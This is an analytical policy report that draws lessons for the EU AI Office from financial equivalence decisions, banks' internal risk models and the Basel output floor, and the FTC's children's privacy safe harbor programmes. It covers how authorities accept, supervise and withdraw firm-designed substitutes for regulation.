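In finance, the European Commission can find that another country's rules and supervision achieve what EU law requires. EU authorities can then rely on foreign firms' compliance with their home rules. The Commission has ended some of these equivalence findings itself, by repealing them or letting them expire, whereas both of the EU's failed findings on American data protection were struck down in court.

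### What the Commission can grant and take back

By July 2019 the European Commission had adopted more than 280 equivalence decisions for over 30 countries, according to its paper *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019). The paper calls each decision a "unilateral and discretionary act" of the EU. A country has no right to an assessment, and the Commission may refuse recognition even if the country meets every criterion. The country's rules must deliver the same outcomes as the EU's in full, but they don't have to be identical.

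The Commission can limit an equivalence decision to a few years, attach conditions, or confine it to certain firms, products or foreign authorities. It can later suspend or withdraw all or part of the decision, allow a transition period, and restore equivalence once the country meets the conditions again. It promises "careful dialogue" during a review, so the country can try to show that its rules still work.

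The Commission also considers factors outside financial regulation, including sanctions, money laundering, tax and "other relevant external policy priorities". It argues that these factors indicate how much risk a country poses to the EU's financial system. This argument is plausible for money laundering, but "external policy priorities" could cover almost any diplomatic dispute.

### Swiss shares and an unfinished treaty

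Since 2018, EU law has required investment firms to trade shares on EU venues or on foreign ones that the Commission has found equivalent. Without such a finding for Switzerland, a bank in Paris could not, in principle, buy Nestlé shares on the Zurich exchange, where they mostly traded.

The Commission recognised the Swiss exchanges in December 2017 for only one year. According to SIX, which runs the main Swiss exchange, the Commission confirmed that Switzerland had fully met the requirements but tied any extension to progress on an "institutional agreement", a proposed treaty on Switzerland's wider relationship with the EU. In December 2018 the Commission extended recognition by six months to give the Swiss time for political consultations. Agence Europe reported that the commissioners judged progress on the treaty "insufficient" on 18 June 2019, and recognition lapsed twelve days later.

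Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure the previous November that barred trading venues in the EU from dealing in Swiss companies' shares. The EU's trading obligation exempted shares that trade only irregularly and infrequently in the EU. Once EU venues stopped trading Swiss shares, the exemption applied and EU firms could keep using the exchange in Zurich.

The Swiss government had estimated that the exchange would lose 70% to 80% of its trading volume with neither recognition nor the countermeasure, according to BloombergQuint's *Why Swiss spat with EU is spilling into stock markets*. SIX's chief executive said in an interview reported by Swissinfo that volumes were instead up 26% in July 2019. SIX's president later said that its share of trading in Swiss companies had risen from about 70% to nearly 100%, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss stock exchange benefited from EU ban, says SIX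 president*.

These figures don't show that investors wanted to trade more Swiss shares. If an exchange's competitors leave and its share of an unchanged market rises from 70% to 100%, its volume grows by 43% (100/70 ≈ 1.43). Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, compared Zurich with exchanges in Amsterdam and Paris and concluded that the lapse had so far left the Swiss exchange neither worse nor better off.

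The effect on investors' trading costs is less clear. The head of the exchange said the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed by 19%, but another analysis reported by Swissinfo found higher costs on public markets, with no clear link to the lapse. SIX's chief executive also warned that the dispute might eventually hurt investment in Swiss financial markets (Mason, 2019, *EU row with Bern*).

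The EU ended the dispute by revising its own trading rule, without recognising the Swiss exchanges again. The revision made Switzerland's countermeasure unnecessary, and Switzerland lifted it for the EU from 1 May 2025 (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council to remove EU from stock exchange protection list*, 2025).

The Commission was legally free to use recognition as a bargaining tool, but doing so made its findings less informative. Investors could not conclude from the lapse that Swiss supervision had deteriorated, and the Swiss supervisor could not regain recognition by improving its supervision. An AI company would be in the same position as the Swiss supervisor if it lost the AI Office's acceptance of its safety framework during a trade dispute between the EU and the United States.

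The expiry date also let the Commission end recognition without adopting a decision. To repeal a finding, it has to publish a legal act with reasons, which critics can examine and perhaps challenge.

### Credit ratings: the EU changed its own rules

Credit rating agencies rate how likely a government or company is to repay its debts. EU banks and insurers may use these ratings for certain regulatory purposes, such as calculating how much capital they need, only if the agency has an accepted legal status. The Commission had found nine countries' rules for agencies equivalent to the EU's, including Canada's in 2012.

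The EU tightened its rules in 2013, partly to deal with credit rating agencies' conflicts of interest, but did not apply the changes when judging other countries' equivalence until 1 June 2018. On 29 July 2019 the Commission renewed its equivalence findings for Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico and the United States, and repealed those for Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada and Singapore. These were its first repeals in this field.

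The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/1277* (2019), on Canada, acknowledged that Canadian law still met the original conditions. Canada had also drafted amendments to keep up, and in November 2017 ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, advised that these would be sufficient if they became law by the deadline. But the Canadian supervisor postponed the amendments and then put them on hold without a new date, so the Commission disregarded them.

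The Commission compared the two sets of rules as follows:

| Subject | EU rule after 2013 | What the Commission found in Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | No rating of a company if someone owns more than 10% of both it and the agency | General duty to have internal controls, but no such ban |
| Confidentiality | Unpublished ratings always count as inside information | Inside information defined, but ratings not automatically included |
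| Methods | Agencies must consult the market on changes and correct errors | Methods must be rigorous and validated, but no duty to consult or correct errors |
| Fees | Based on costs and non-discriminatory | No such requirement |

This is close to a rule-by-rule test, even though the Commission's policy is to judge outcomes. The Commission cited no Canadian rating that a large shareholder had distorted, and no evidence that Canadian agencies had misused confidential information. The missing rules may still have mattered, since distorted ratings are hard to detect from outside. But under an outcome test, the Commission would have examined how well Canada's general duty to control conflicts of interest worked in practice.

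The repeals had little practical effect. Only agencies from Japan, Mexico and the United States had obtained the certification that equivalence made possible, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *EU credit rating equivalence decisions repealed*. Agencies from other countries could use a separate route, endorsement, in which an agency registered in the EU takes responsibility for ratings from a foreign agency in its group. Singapore's regulator announced that agencies there already used endorsement and would keep their access (Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Ratings issued by credit rating agencies in Singapore* (2019)).

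This also helps explain why the five countries didn't change their laws. The Commission said they had decided against it "given the scale of activity to be covered". New rules on rating agencies would have taken up their supervisors' time and cost their agencies money, for a status that nobody was using.

Valdis Dombrovskis, then the commissioner responsible, said the repeals set "some kind of a precedent for monitoring adherence", as quoted in MercoPress' *EU warns Argentina and Brazil on credit agencies ratings regulations* (2019). The repeals showed that the Commission would check old findings against new law, but they are much weaker evidence that it would withdraw a finding that European firms relied on.

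The EU handled the timing well. It gave the five countries five years before the new rules counted, and the repeals came fourteen months after that. The AI Office could also set a date from which a revised Code applies to companies that rely on alternative means, so that they know when to redo their gap analyses. Five years would be too long, because a company may replace its models several times in that period.

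### UK clearing houses: three deadlines

When the UK left the EU, it copied EU law on clearing houses into its own and kept the same supervisor, the Bank of England. Equivalence should therefore have been easy to establish. The European Commission granted it in September 2020, but only until June 2022, because it wanted EU firms to use London clearing houses less.

| Commission's decision | Expiry date | Main reason for the time limit |
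|---|---|---|
| 21 September 2020 | 30 June 2022 | Avoid an abrupt loss of access after Brexit |
| 8 February 2022 | 30 June 2025 | Allow more time to build clearing capacity in the EU |
| 30 January 2025 | 30 June 2028 | Let new rules on EU firms take effect and assess them |

In its latest decision, *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025), the European Commission says that one UK clearing house clears more than 90% of privately negotiated interest rate derivatives in euros. ESMA's *First Annual Report of the Joint Monitoring Mechanism* (2026) gives figures for the end of 2024 that imply a somewhat lower share. EU clearing houses held roughly 20% of €82 trillion in one type of contract, 33% of €40 trillion in another and 6% of €53 trillion in a third. That comes to about €33 trillion out of €175 trillion, which leaves 81% in London.

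The EU has reason to worry about this even if British rules are excellent. In a crisis, a London clearing house could demand more collateral from European banks or stop accepting some EU governments' bonds. If the clearing house itself got into trouble, the British authorities' priorities might differ from the EU's. A comparison of rules does not address these concerns, which are about who makes decisions in an emergency.

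EU law lets the authorities withdraw recognition from a single clearing service rather than the whole clearing house. ESMA (2021) considered doing this to three London services that it judged substantially important to the EU's financial stability. It found risks that existing law might not fully mitigate, but concluded that the costs of withdrawal outweighed the benefits. Even this partial withdrawal would have been costly because European banks relied on these services the most.

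The Commission states in its 2025 decision that it may revoke equivalence "at any time". A bank deciding whether to leave London has to estimate how likely that is. Suppose, with invented figures, that moving its swaps before the deadline would cost a bank €10 million, while losing access abruptly would cost it €60 million. Moving early makes sense only if the chance of losing access is above one in six. Each extension gives the bank a reason to lower its estimate. The more banks stay in London, the more revocation would damage the EU, which makes the Commission even less likely to revoke.

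A bank that moves its clearing to the EU before others do may also find fewer trading partners there and lose the benefit of offsetting its positions against each other in one place. So even banks that would be content to clear in the EU if everyone did may wait for others to move first.

Dependence may also affect how the Commission judges equivalence. One condition for recognition is that a country has an effective system for recognising foreign clearing houses. In 2025 the Commission noted that the UK had suspended key parts of its system for at least three years and that this created legal uncertainty, but it considered the condition met "at this point in time". It had been much less forgiving of Canada, though the comparison isn't exact, because the gap in the UK's system did not concern the safety of clearing houses in London.

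The Commission's policy is to demand stronger assurances from countries whose firms matter most to EU markets. That makes sense when it first considers recognition, but these countries' recognition is also the hardest to withdraw later, so the early assessment has to be especially good.

### Reducing dependence before the next deadline

For years the Commission urged European firms to reduce their exposure to London. A law that took effect in December 2024 instead requires certain firms to keep an "active account" at an EU clearing house. Those with more than €6 billion of the relevant contracts must also clear a representative number of trades there. Firms have to test each year whether the account could handle a sudden transfer of business.

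The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, thinks the rule may reduce what it calls "lock-in power", because firms will have a working alternative. The board expects the rule to do less to limit the losses the EU would suffer if a London clearing house failed, since firms can leave most of their business there, and to leave British authorities' control over the rules there unchanged.

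To make its threat of revocation credible, the Commission most needs a working alternative. Firms would have to be able to move their swaps to Paris or Frankfurt quickly and find other parties ready to trade there, but the Commission doesn't need to move every swap in advance.

The results so far are modest. ESMA's *Preliminary Assessment of the Effectiveness of the Active Account Requirement* (2026) reports that London's share of the initial margin posted by EU clearing members fell from 58% to 51% between late 2024 and late 2025. The share fell because members posted more margin in the EU, not because they posted less in London. If the amount in London stayed the same, the amount in the EU must have risen by about a third. ESMA warns that margin also reflects other products and market conditions, so the new rule may not explain the whole change.

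Smaller firms increased the share of their clearing done in the EU by more, on average, than larger firms did, and some left London entirely. The largest banks kept substantial positions in London, which still cleared more than 90% of some products. In November 2026 the French bank BNP Paribas reported a significant shift towards EU clearing houses (Jakubowski, 2026, *EU clearing shift accelerates under EMIR 3.0, BNP Paribas says*). ESMA plans its full assessment for 2027, which leaves the Commission little time to act on it before recognition expires in June 2028.

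Regulators could ask for something similar from hospitals or banks that depend on one company's AI model. If the hospitals and banks had tested a second supplier's model, the AI Office could restrict the first company's model without shutting down their services. The AI Act's rules for model providers don't impose this duty on the providers' customers, so it would probably require new legislation.

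### Choices about how a finding ends

An expiry date would be more useful if the authority also had to publish an assessment several months beforehand, explaining why it would or would not renew the finding. Users of Swiss exchanges learned of the commissioners' negative judgement only twelve days before equivalence lapsed. The Commission extended recognition of UK clearing houses about five months before each deadline, which gave firms more certainty but also less reason to hurry.

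The notice period should depend on why equivalence is withdrawn. When the EU tightens its own rules, foreign firms have done nothing wrong and need time to adapt. But if a supervisor discovers that a company has been falsifying its safety tests, a long notice period prolongs the danger.

The authority can also protect existing users while preventing new dependence. The 2025 decision covers only clearing houses established and authorised in the UK at the end of 2020, so a new one in London cannot use it. The AI Office could stop accepting a company's framework for new models while older ones stayed on the market. This would be reasonable if the framework had merely fallen behind the state of the art, but not if a flaw in it had left a dangerous model in use.

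A threat to withdraw equivalence is more believable when the regulator can withdraw it for only the deficient part and the rest can continue on its own. The AI Office might, for example, still accept a company's security measures but reject its safeguards against biological misuse and require better ones before the next release. It would need a record of which parts of the framework it had accepted and on what evidence. If no formal decision contains that record, the Office would have to start keeping one on its own initiative.

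## Substitutes designed by firms: bank risk models and children's privacy programmes

An AI company that offers its own safety framework instead of the Code is a private firm with a stake in the result. A bank that calculates its own capital requirement also has a stake, because the less risk it reports, the less of its shareholders' money it has to tie up. American organisations that check children's websites for privacy have a similar interest, since the websites pay their fees. By contrast, a foreign government that applies for equivalence doesn't usually earn money each time its rules understate a risk.

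### Capital and risk weights

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders rather than depositors and other lenders. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with more capital can survive more bad loans. The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from the main economies, agrees on minimum capital requirements that each country puts into its own law.

The basic requirement is that a bank hold capital equal to 8% of its risk-weighted assets. To calculate these, the bank multiplies each loan by a percentage, the risk weight, and adds up the results. Under the Basel Committee's first agreement, in 1988, an ordinary loan to a company had a weight of 100% whether the company was thriving or close to bankruptcy. Banks therefore had a reason to prefer riskier borrowers, whose loans paid more interest but required no more capital.

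The second agreement, Basel II, took effect in Germany in 2007. It kept fixed weights as the standard method for companies without a credit rating, but let banks use their own models instead. A bank that uses its own model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within the next year, and a formula in the rules turns that estimate into a risk weight. The models were meant to be more accurate than the fixed weights.

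### One loan under both methods

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans to companies in Germany. The median estimated probability of default was 0.38%. If a bank lends €10 million, without collateral, to a large company with that probability and no credit rating, it needs €10 million × 100% × 8% = €800,000 of capital under the standard method.

With an approved model, the calculation has more steps:

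1. The formula assumes a year so bad that only one in a thousand should be worse. In such a year, about 8.3% of borrowers like this one would default.
2. The bank loses 45% of each defaulted loan, a fixed value in the simpler version of the method. That makes 3.75% of everything it has lent to such borrowers.
3. The bank subtracts the loss it expects in an average year, 0.38% × 45% = 0.17%, because interest payments should cover it. This leaves 3.58%.
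4. Adjustments for the length of the loan and for the overall level of the formula raise the result to 5.19%, which corresponds to a risk weight of 65%.

The bank now needs €519,000, which is €281,000 less. If the loan earns a profit of €60,000 a year, the return on the bank's capital rises from 7.5% to 11.6%.

If the borrower's true probability of default is 0.54%, the bank should have held €609,000. The error lets the bank hold €90,000 less capital against this loan alone. It amounts to one extra default a year among about 625 borrowers, which a bank could easily put down to bad luck.

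### How German supervisors approved the models

Behn and colleagues describe a closely monitored approval process. A bank first submitted a plan listing the loan portfolios it wanted to move to the new method within five years. For each portfolio, the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring and managing credit risk. Supervisors examined the model and delayed approval if they were dissatisfied.

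After approval, the bank had to move the whole portfolio to the model permanently, so it could not use the model only for the loans where it gave the most favourable results. With a few exceptions, it eventually had to move all its other portfolios too. It also had to compare its estimates with actual defaults every year and correct the model if the two were inconsistent.

The AI Act has nothing this detailed on alternative means of compliance. Requiring three years of internal use is a particularly good idea, because a bank that relies on a bad model for its own lending will probably lose money. But the requirement works only if the bank actually relies on the model. A loan officer can charge a borrower based on one estimate of the risk while the bank reports a different one to its supervisor.

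The Basel Committee also rewarded banks for choosing the substitute. It set the formula so that models would require slightly less capital on average, to compensate banks for the cost of building them. Only the largest banks found this worthwhile. Of the 1,603 German banks in the study, 45 applied, but those 45 had made about half of the loans.

### What the German banks reported

Supervisors approved portfolios gradually, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under the standard method. The bank estimated default probabilities for both, but the estimates affected its capital requirement only in the approved portfolios. Behn and colleagues used this difference to test whether banks reported less risk when doing so lowered their capital requirements. Their data came from the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million.

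| Year | Approved portfolios: reported probability | Approved portfolios: actual default rate | Other portfolios: reported probability | Other portfolios: actual default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

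Every year, more borrowers defaulted in the approved portfolios than the banks had predicted. In the other portfolios, the same banks predicted slightly too many defaults every year. The financial crisis can't explain the difference, because it affected both groups and the gap persisted through the recovery.

The two groups might still have contained different kinds of borrowers, so the economists looked at companies that had borrowed from one bank under an approved model and from another under the standard method. Both banks estimated the chance that the same company would default within a year. The estimates made under approved models, which affected capital, were 22% to 29% lower.

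The errors were largest for the borrowers that banks rated safest. Banks put the average probability of default in this group at 0.06%, but the actual rate was 0.53%, nearly nine times as high. These are also the borrowers for whom a slightly lower estimate saves banks the most capital. The next table divides the loans under approved models into four groups with equal numbers of loans and shows the capital required for each €100 of unsecured lending.

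| Reported probability of default | Capital using reported probabilities | Capital using actual default rates |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | €13.50 | €14.30 |

Across all these loans, using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement by 76%, from €45.6 billion to €80.3 billion. A flat 8% requirement on the €1,003 billion of unsecured lending would have come to €80.2 billion. On this rough calculation, the banks' models let them hold much less capital only because the default estimates were too low. However, the period included a severe recession, and default rates over a longer, calmer period might have justified part of the saving.

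### Deliberate or not

The banks may have believed their own estimates. When several banks compete for a borrower, the one whose model gives the lowest estimate of risk can offer the best terms and win the loan. That bank then ends up with many borrowers it has overrated, even if its model is right on average. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have happened, but they found that banks charged higher interest on loans in the approved portfolios, 8.8% on average compared with 7.9% elsewhere, and that the difference also appeared for loans to the same company in the same year. A bank that sincerely thought a borrower was safer would probably charge it less.

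The interest rates are good evidence but not conclusive. The researchers had to infer them from repayment schedules and company accounts, and the strictest comparison uses fewer than 1,700 observations.

The underestimates were worse for new loans. A loan officer has some discretion over a new customer, for example in judging the quality of its managers, and can leave out unfavourable information without altering the approved model. Supervisors would have noticed if banks had lowered their estimates for existing customers when a portfolio moved to the new method, and banks do not seem to have done so.

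Supervisors also examined one model at a time. Suppose a model predicts that 1% of borrowers will default, but the true rate is 1.5%. In a portfolio of 400 loans, the supervisor expects four defaults and sees about six. Even if the model were correct, six or more defaults would occur about one year in five, so the supervisor can't prove that the model is wrong. In 50,000 loans from many banks, 750 defaults instead of 500 would clearly show that the predictions were too low. The economists had data on loans from many banks, including interest rates that supervisors did not normally see.

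The approved models were better than the others at identifying which borrowers would default. But a model can rank borrowers correctly and still understate the risk of all of them, just as a thermometer that reads five degrees too low still shows which of two days was hotter. An examiner who mainly tests the ranking may therefore approve such a model.

### Different banks' estimates for the same loan

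Several banks often share a large American loan, and each gives the authorities its own estimate of the borrower's risk. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 banks' estimates from 2010 to 2013 with the median estimate for each loan. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median and another's were 69% above it.

Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A bank whose main capital ratio was one percentage point lower gave estimated probabilities of default that were about 0.07 percentage points lower. The relationship was stronger for privately owned borrowers, where there is less public information to contradict a bank's estimates. It also held when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, so a consistently more relaxed view of risk at some banks doesn't fully explain it.

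For example, a bank that reduces an estimate from 1.5% to 0.8% benefits because a typical loan's risk weight falls from about 90% to 75%, and the required capital falls by a sixth. But some banks in the sample were in a trial period in which their models did not yet determine their capital. The study also compared banks only with each other, so it would have found no bias if all 15 had been too optimistic by the same amount.

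Plosser and Santos found that weaker banks understated risk more for riskier borrowers, and they kept this finding in the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). In the German data, however, Behn and colleagues found the largest errors for the safest borrowers. Both groups say self-interest predicts their result. Behn and colleagues argue that a small reduction in estimated risk saves the most capital on a safe loan, while Plosser and Santos argue that a bank needs a larger reduction on a risky loan to save the same amount. If self-interest can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence for it. The comparisons of risk estimates for the same borrower and the link with weak capital are better evidence.

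Some of the disagreement is also honest. In *Banking on Disagreement*, Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues use similar American data and find that lenders' views of a borrower's risk differ more for larger loans and larger groups of lenders.

### The Basel Committee's test portfolios

Supervisors can also give banks the same set of borrowers and ask how much capital each bank would hold. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) compared how 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions assessed the same governments, banks and companies. The committee then calculated how much a capital ratio of 10% would change if each bank replaced its own risk weights with the group's median. The ratio would change by less than one percentage point for 22 of the banks, and by up to two points in either direction for the most extreme.

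The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but differed on how risky each one was. They differed most over governments, which rarely default and so provide little data for a model. AI companies have the same difficulty with catastrophic misuse, with even fewer past cases to draw on.

The committee's findings are more favourable to the models than the German study's. The committee examined actual lending by over a hundred banks and found that up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights reflected real differences in the banks' assets. A bank that lends mostly to safe borrowers should have lower weights, so a supervisor who treated every low figure as cheating would usually be wrong.

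A test portfolio is cheap to run and reveals outliers, but its benchmark is the median bank, so it can't detect optimism that all banks share. Banks also know they are being tested, and may assess a hypothetical borrower more carefully than a customer whose business they want.

The AI Office could adapt the method by sending several companies the same test results from an unnamed model and asking each whether the model had reached the company's own threshold for dangerous biological ability. If one company said no when the others said yes, the Office would know to examine that company first.

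### Trading risk and JPMorgan's new model

Banks also use models for the assets they trade. A common measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small, specified share of days. In January 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of a test of 15 banks' trading models. Its later report on loans found variation roughly similar to that in the trading test.

Supervisors can check a bank's reported value at risk by counting the days on which losses exceed it. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2016) found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded its reported risk levels substantially more often in the next quarter. The underreporting was especially high when the whole financial system was under stress, when supervisors most need accurate figures.

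In early 2012, JPMorgan changed the model its investment office used to calculate value at risk, and the reported figure roughly halved. Anyone who saw only the new figure would have thought the office had cut its risk, when the bank had instead changed how it measured that risk. The office then lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The model did not itself cause the losses, and a lower figure does not prove that a new model is wrong.

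A supervisor can guard against this by requiring the bank to run both models for a time and explain the difference. The same precaution would suit an AI company that redesigns its evaluations and then announces that its latest model falls below a threshold it would have exceeded under the old ones.

### The floor at 72.5%

The committee's later Basel III reforms limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models. Under the "output floor", a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. If every loan the bank made were like the €10 million example, it would need at least €800,000 × 72.5% = €580,000 of capital for each, instead of the €519,000 calculated with its model. That is still less than the €609,000 it would need if the true probability of default were 0.54%, but it removes about two thirds of the shortfall.

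The floor's great advantage over approval tests is that a supervisor can apply it without proving, or even suspecting, that a model is biased. Gathering enough defaults to prove bias takes a long time.

But the floor applies to the bank's total, so risky loans can keep a bank above it even when its models require too little for safe ones. Suppose half of a bank's lending is in the safest group in the German table and half is in the riskiest. Its models require an average of (€1.90 + €13.50) / 2 = €7.70 for each €100. The floor is €5.80, so it has no effect, even though the requirement would have been €10.20 if it were based on actual default rates. For all the German loans, a floor of €5.80 would have added about €12.6 billion, a little over a third of the missing €34.7 billion. This assumes a standard weight of 100% for every loan and ignores the banks' other assets.

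Banks object, with some justification, that the floor makes the rules less sensitive to risk. A bank that lends only to very safe companies might need €1.90 of capital for each €100 it lends, according to an accurate model, but the floor would make it hold €5.80. As long as the floor determines its total, the bank can replace a very safe borrower with a somewhat riskier one and earn more interest without holding more capital. The same distortion originally led the committee to allow models.

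The objection would be stronger if the low estimates were reliable. In the German data, the loans that banks called safest needed €6.10 at actual default rates, slightly more than the floor. But a bank with a well-tested model would still suffer for other banks' errors. The Basel Committee could have let supervisors lower the floor for banks whose predictions had been accurate for many years, but that would have brought back much of the work of judging each model.

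### The floor in the EU, Britain and the United States in 2026

The committee originally wanted countries to start applying these reforms in January 2022. According to an overview on JD Supra, it postponed the date by a year because of Covid-19 and allowed five more years to phase in the floor. The main jurisdictions have since taken different approaches.

The EU is phasing in the floor, and the last transitional arrangements run until 2032, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. Britain's regulator published its final rules in January 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027, and the floor reaches its full level on 1 January 2030, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Banks may keep their existing trading models for a further year, until January 2028. Eurofi (2026), the record of a European financial forum, says this leaves open the possibility of aligning with the forthcoming American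 rules.

The largest American banks have to calculate their capital requirement with both their own models and the standard method, then use the stricter result, as the law firm Moore & Van Allen explains. This works like a floor at 100% of the standard requirement, because a bank can't use its model to go below it. In March 2026 the US agencies proposed to replace this system. The Federal Reserve's board voted six to one for the plan, and the agencies invited comments until 18 June, according to the law firm Freshfields.

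The proposal would end most use of banks' own models for credit risk, leaving little for a floor to limit. But it would keep models for trading, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported that the proposal omits the floor for banks' markets businesses. That omission is hard to reconcile with the evidence that weakly capitalised banks understate their trading risk.

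The American plan led to calls in Europe for similar relief. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, replied that the plan sets no precedent for relaxing the EU's floor, because the Americans would mostly remove the models that the floor is meant to restrain. It added that the full reforms would raise EU banks' capital requirements only slightly overall, and that there was no evidence that such requirements had constrained lending in the euro area. A few banks could still face a large increase, but they would be the ones whose models differ most from the standard method.

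### How the FTC approves children's privacy programmes

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) and the rule that implements it require websites and apps to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. The FTC enforces the rule, but it may approve private "safe harbor" programmes that supervise their own members. These programmes are separate from the Safe Harbor scheme for transatlantic data.

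An organisation that wants to run a programme submits its guidelines to the FTC. The rule, as reproduced in the official eCFR, requires the guidelines to give children "substantially the same or greater protections" than its own main provisions. The programme must also have an effective, mandatory system for independently assessing its members, and must discipline those that break the guidelines. The FTC publishes the application for comment and must give a written decision within 180 days.

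In 2014 the FTC asked the public four questions about one applicant, iKeepSafe, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Only one concerned whether the programme's protections matched the rule's. The others were whether its checks were effective, whether members had sufficient incentives to comply, and whether consumers could get complaints resolved. The FTC thus recognised that good guidelines achieve little without supervision. But an applicant can offer only plans for supervision before its programme starts, so the FTC has to decide the other three questions largely on promises.

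The FTC deems members of these programmes to comply with the rule. When it approved one called kidSAFE, it said that in most circumstances members would face the programme's own review and discipline "in lieu of formal FTC investigation". A lenient programme therefore does more harm than a useless privacy label would, because it also makes an FTC investigation less likely.

### TRUSTe's missed checks

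The FTC approved TRUSTe's programme in 2001. TRUSTe also sold other privacy seals, including one for the transatlantic scheme, and told the public that it rechecked every company each year. In November 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also accused TRUSTe of letting clients describe it as a non-profit after it had become a for-profit company.

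The allegation covers TRUSTe's seals in general, so it doesn't show how many of the missed checks involved children's websites. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, according to a law firm's summary on JD Supra. That is less than $200 for each missed check. If each check would have cost more than that, TRUSTe saved money by skipping them, even after paying the settlement.

The final order, which the FTC (2015) announced the following March, prohibits TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies. It also requires extra reporting on the children's programme, and MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* says TRUSTe must file these reports annually for ten years. A coalition of advocacy groups had called the terms too weak. The FTC did not withdraw its approval of the programme.

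New York's attorney general later brought a case against TRUSTe over the quality of its checks on children's websites. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, the state alleged that TRUSTe sometimes failed to scan members' sites for prohibited tracking by other companies during its annual reviews. The state also alleged that when TRUSTe did find such tracking, it sometimes didn't tell the member, or accepted the member's word that the tracking was legal. Another law firm, Hunton, reports that TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to strengthen its assessments.

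The two cases call for different remedies, because an official can find missed reviews by counting, but somebody has to repeat a few reviews to find those that omitted the most important test. The AI Office would also need to repeat some outside evaluations, because an evaluator's report can arrive on time and describe many tests but omit the one most likely to reveal a dangerous ability.

### Aristotle's removal and the 2025 changes

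Aristotle International had run an approved programme since 2012. In early 2021 the FTC warned Aristotle that it might not have monitored its members enough. The FTC found Aristotle's reply inadequate, and staff told the company that they would recommend revoking its approval. Aristotle withdrew on 1 June, before the commissioners had voted. It was the first organisation to leave the approved list over such concerns since the rule took effect two decades earlier, and six others remained.

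Samuel Levine, then acting head of consumer protection at the FTC, said there was a "clear conflict of interest" when website operators and app developers fund the organisations that police them. Aristotle denied intentionally disregarding the standards, in a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Aristotle Removed From COPPA 'Safe Harbor' Program*. Because Aristotle withdrew, the FTC never had to prove its case or publish a full account of what the company had failed to check. That saved time, but the other programmes learned less about what the FTC considers adequate monitoring.

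Levine's criticism applies to every approved programme that relies on members' fees, so removing one doesn't solve the problem. A strict programme risks losing members to a more lenient one, much as foreign farmers could choose a convenient organic inspector under the EU's old law. A programme funded by fees can still assess its members honestly, since it would have nothing left to sell if it lost its approval. But the threat of removal has to be believable, and the FTC went twenty years without removing a programme.

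Changes to the rule in 2025 require programmes to identify their members publicly and report periodically to the FTC, according to *COPPA-312.11*, a summary by the compliance company The Art of Service. *Foghorn Whistle Blows*, an article by BBB National Programs, which runs an approved programme, also describes new transparency and reporting duties. With public lists, researchers can test members' websites for trackers. An outside consultancy could expose the false claims under the transatlantic scheme only because officials had published a list. Members can still pay the organisation that assesses them.

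### Who pays, who sees the evidence and what happens after a failure

| | Bank models | Children's privacy programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the substitute | The bank | The organisation that runs the programme |
| Who pays for the assessment | The bank pays staff to test its model, but a public supervisor decides on approval | Members pay the programme that assesses them |
| What the authority sees | Many banks' estimates, and later their defaults | Mainly what the programme reports, unless the FTC investigates |
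| How errors come to light | Defaults exceed predictions | Someone examines a website for prohibited tracking |
| Fallback | Standard weights limit how low the bank's requirement can go | Former members must show the FTC directly that they obey its rule |

Public approval didn't prevent German banks from underestimating risk, so replacing a paid assessor with an official isn't enough. The official also needs evidence that the firm doesn't control. Loan defaults provide this evidence for banks, since a bank can't easily hide for long that a large borrower has stopped paying. But a parent will rarely notice that an app has passed a child's data to an advertiser, so the FTC can't wait for complaints.

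The fallbacks also work differently. The output floor limits the damage from a bad model while the bank keeps using it. The FTC's rule takes over only after a programme has lost its approval, and it does not help children whose data an app collected earlier. But the rule makes removing a programme's approval much less disruptive than ending recognition of a London clearing house would be. When Aristotle left, its members could keep operating if they followed the rule or joined another programme.

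An AI company designs its own framework, runs many of the tests and usually pays any outside evaluators. If the AI Office rejects the framework, it can't require the company to follow the Code instead, because signing is voluntary. It can still order the company to reduce a risk or restrict a model, but it first has to establish that something is wrong.

The nearest equivalent to the output floor would be a few safeguards that every model above a certain size must have, however safe it looks in its developer's own tests. Strong protection against theft would be a sensible one, since a company that has underestimated a model can't take back a stolen copy. Some companies with harmless models would pay for protection they didn't need, as careful banks do under the floor.

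## A worked comparison of one company's framework with the Code

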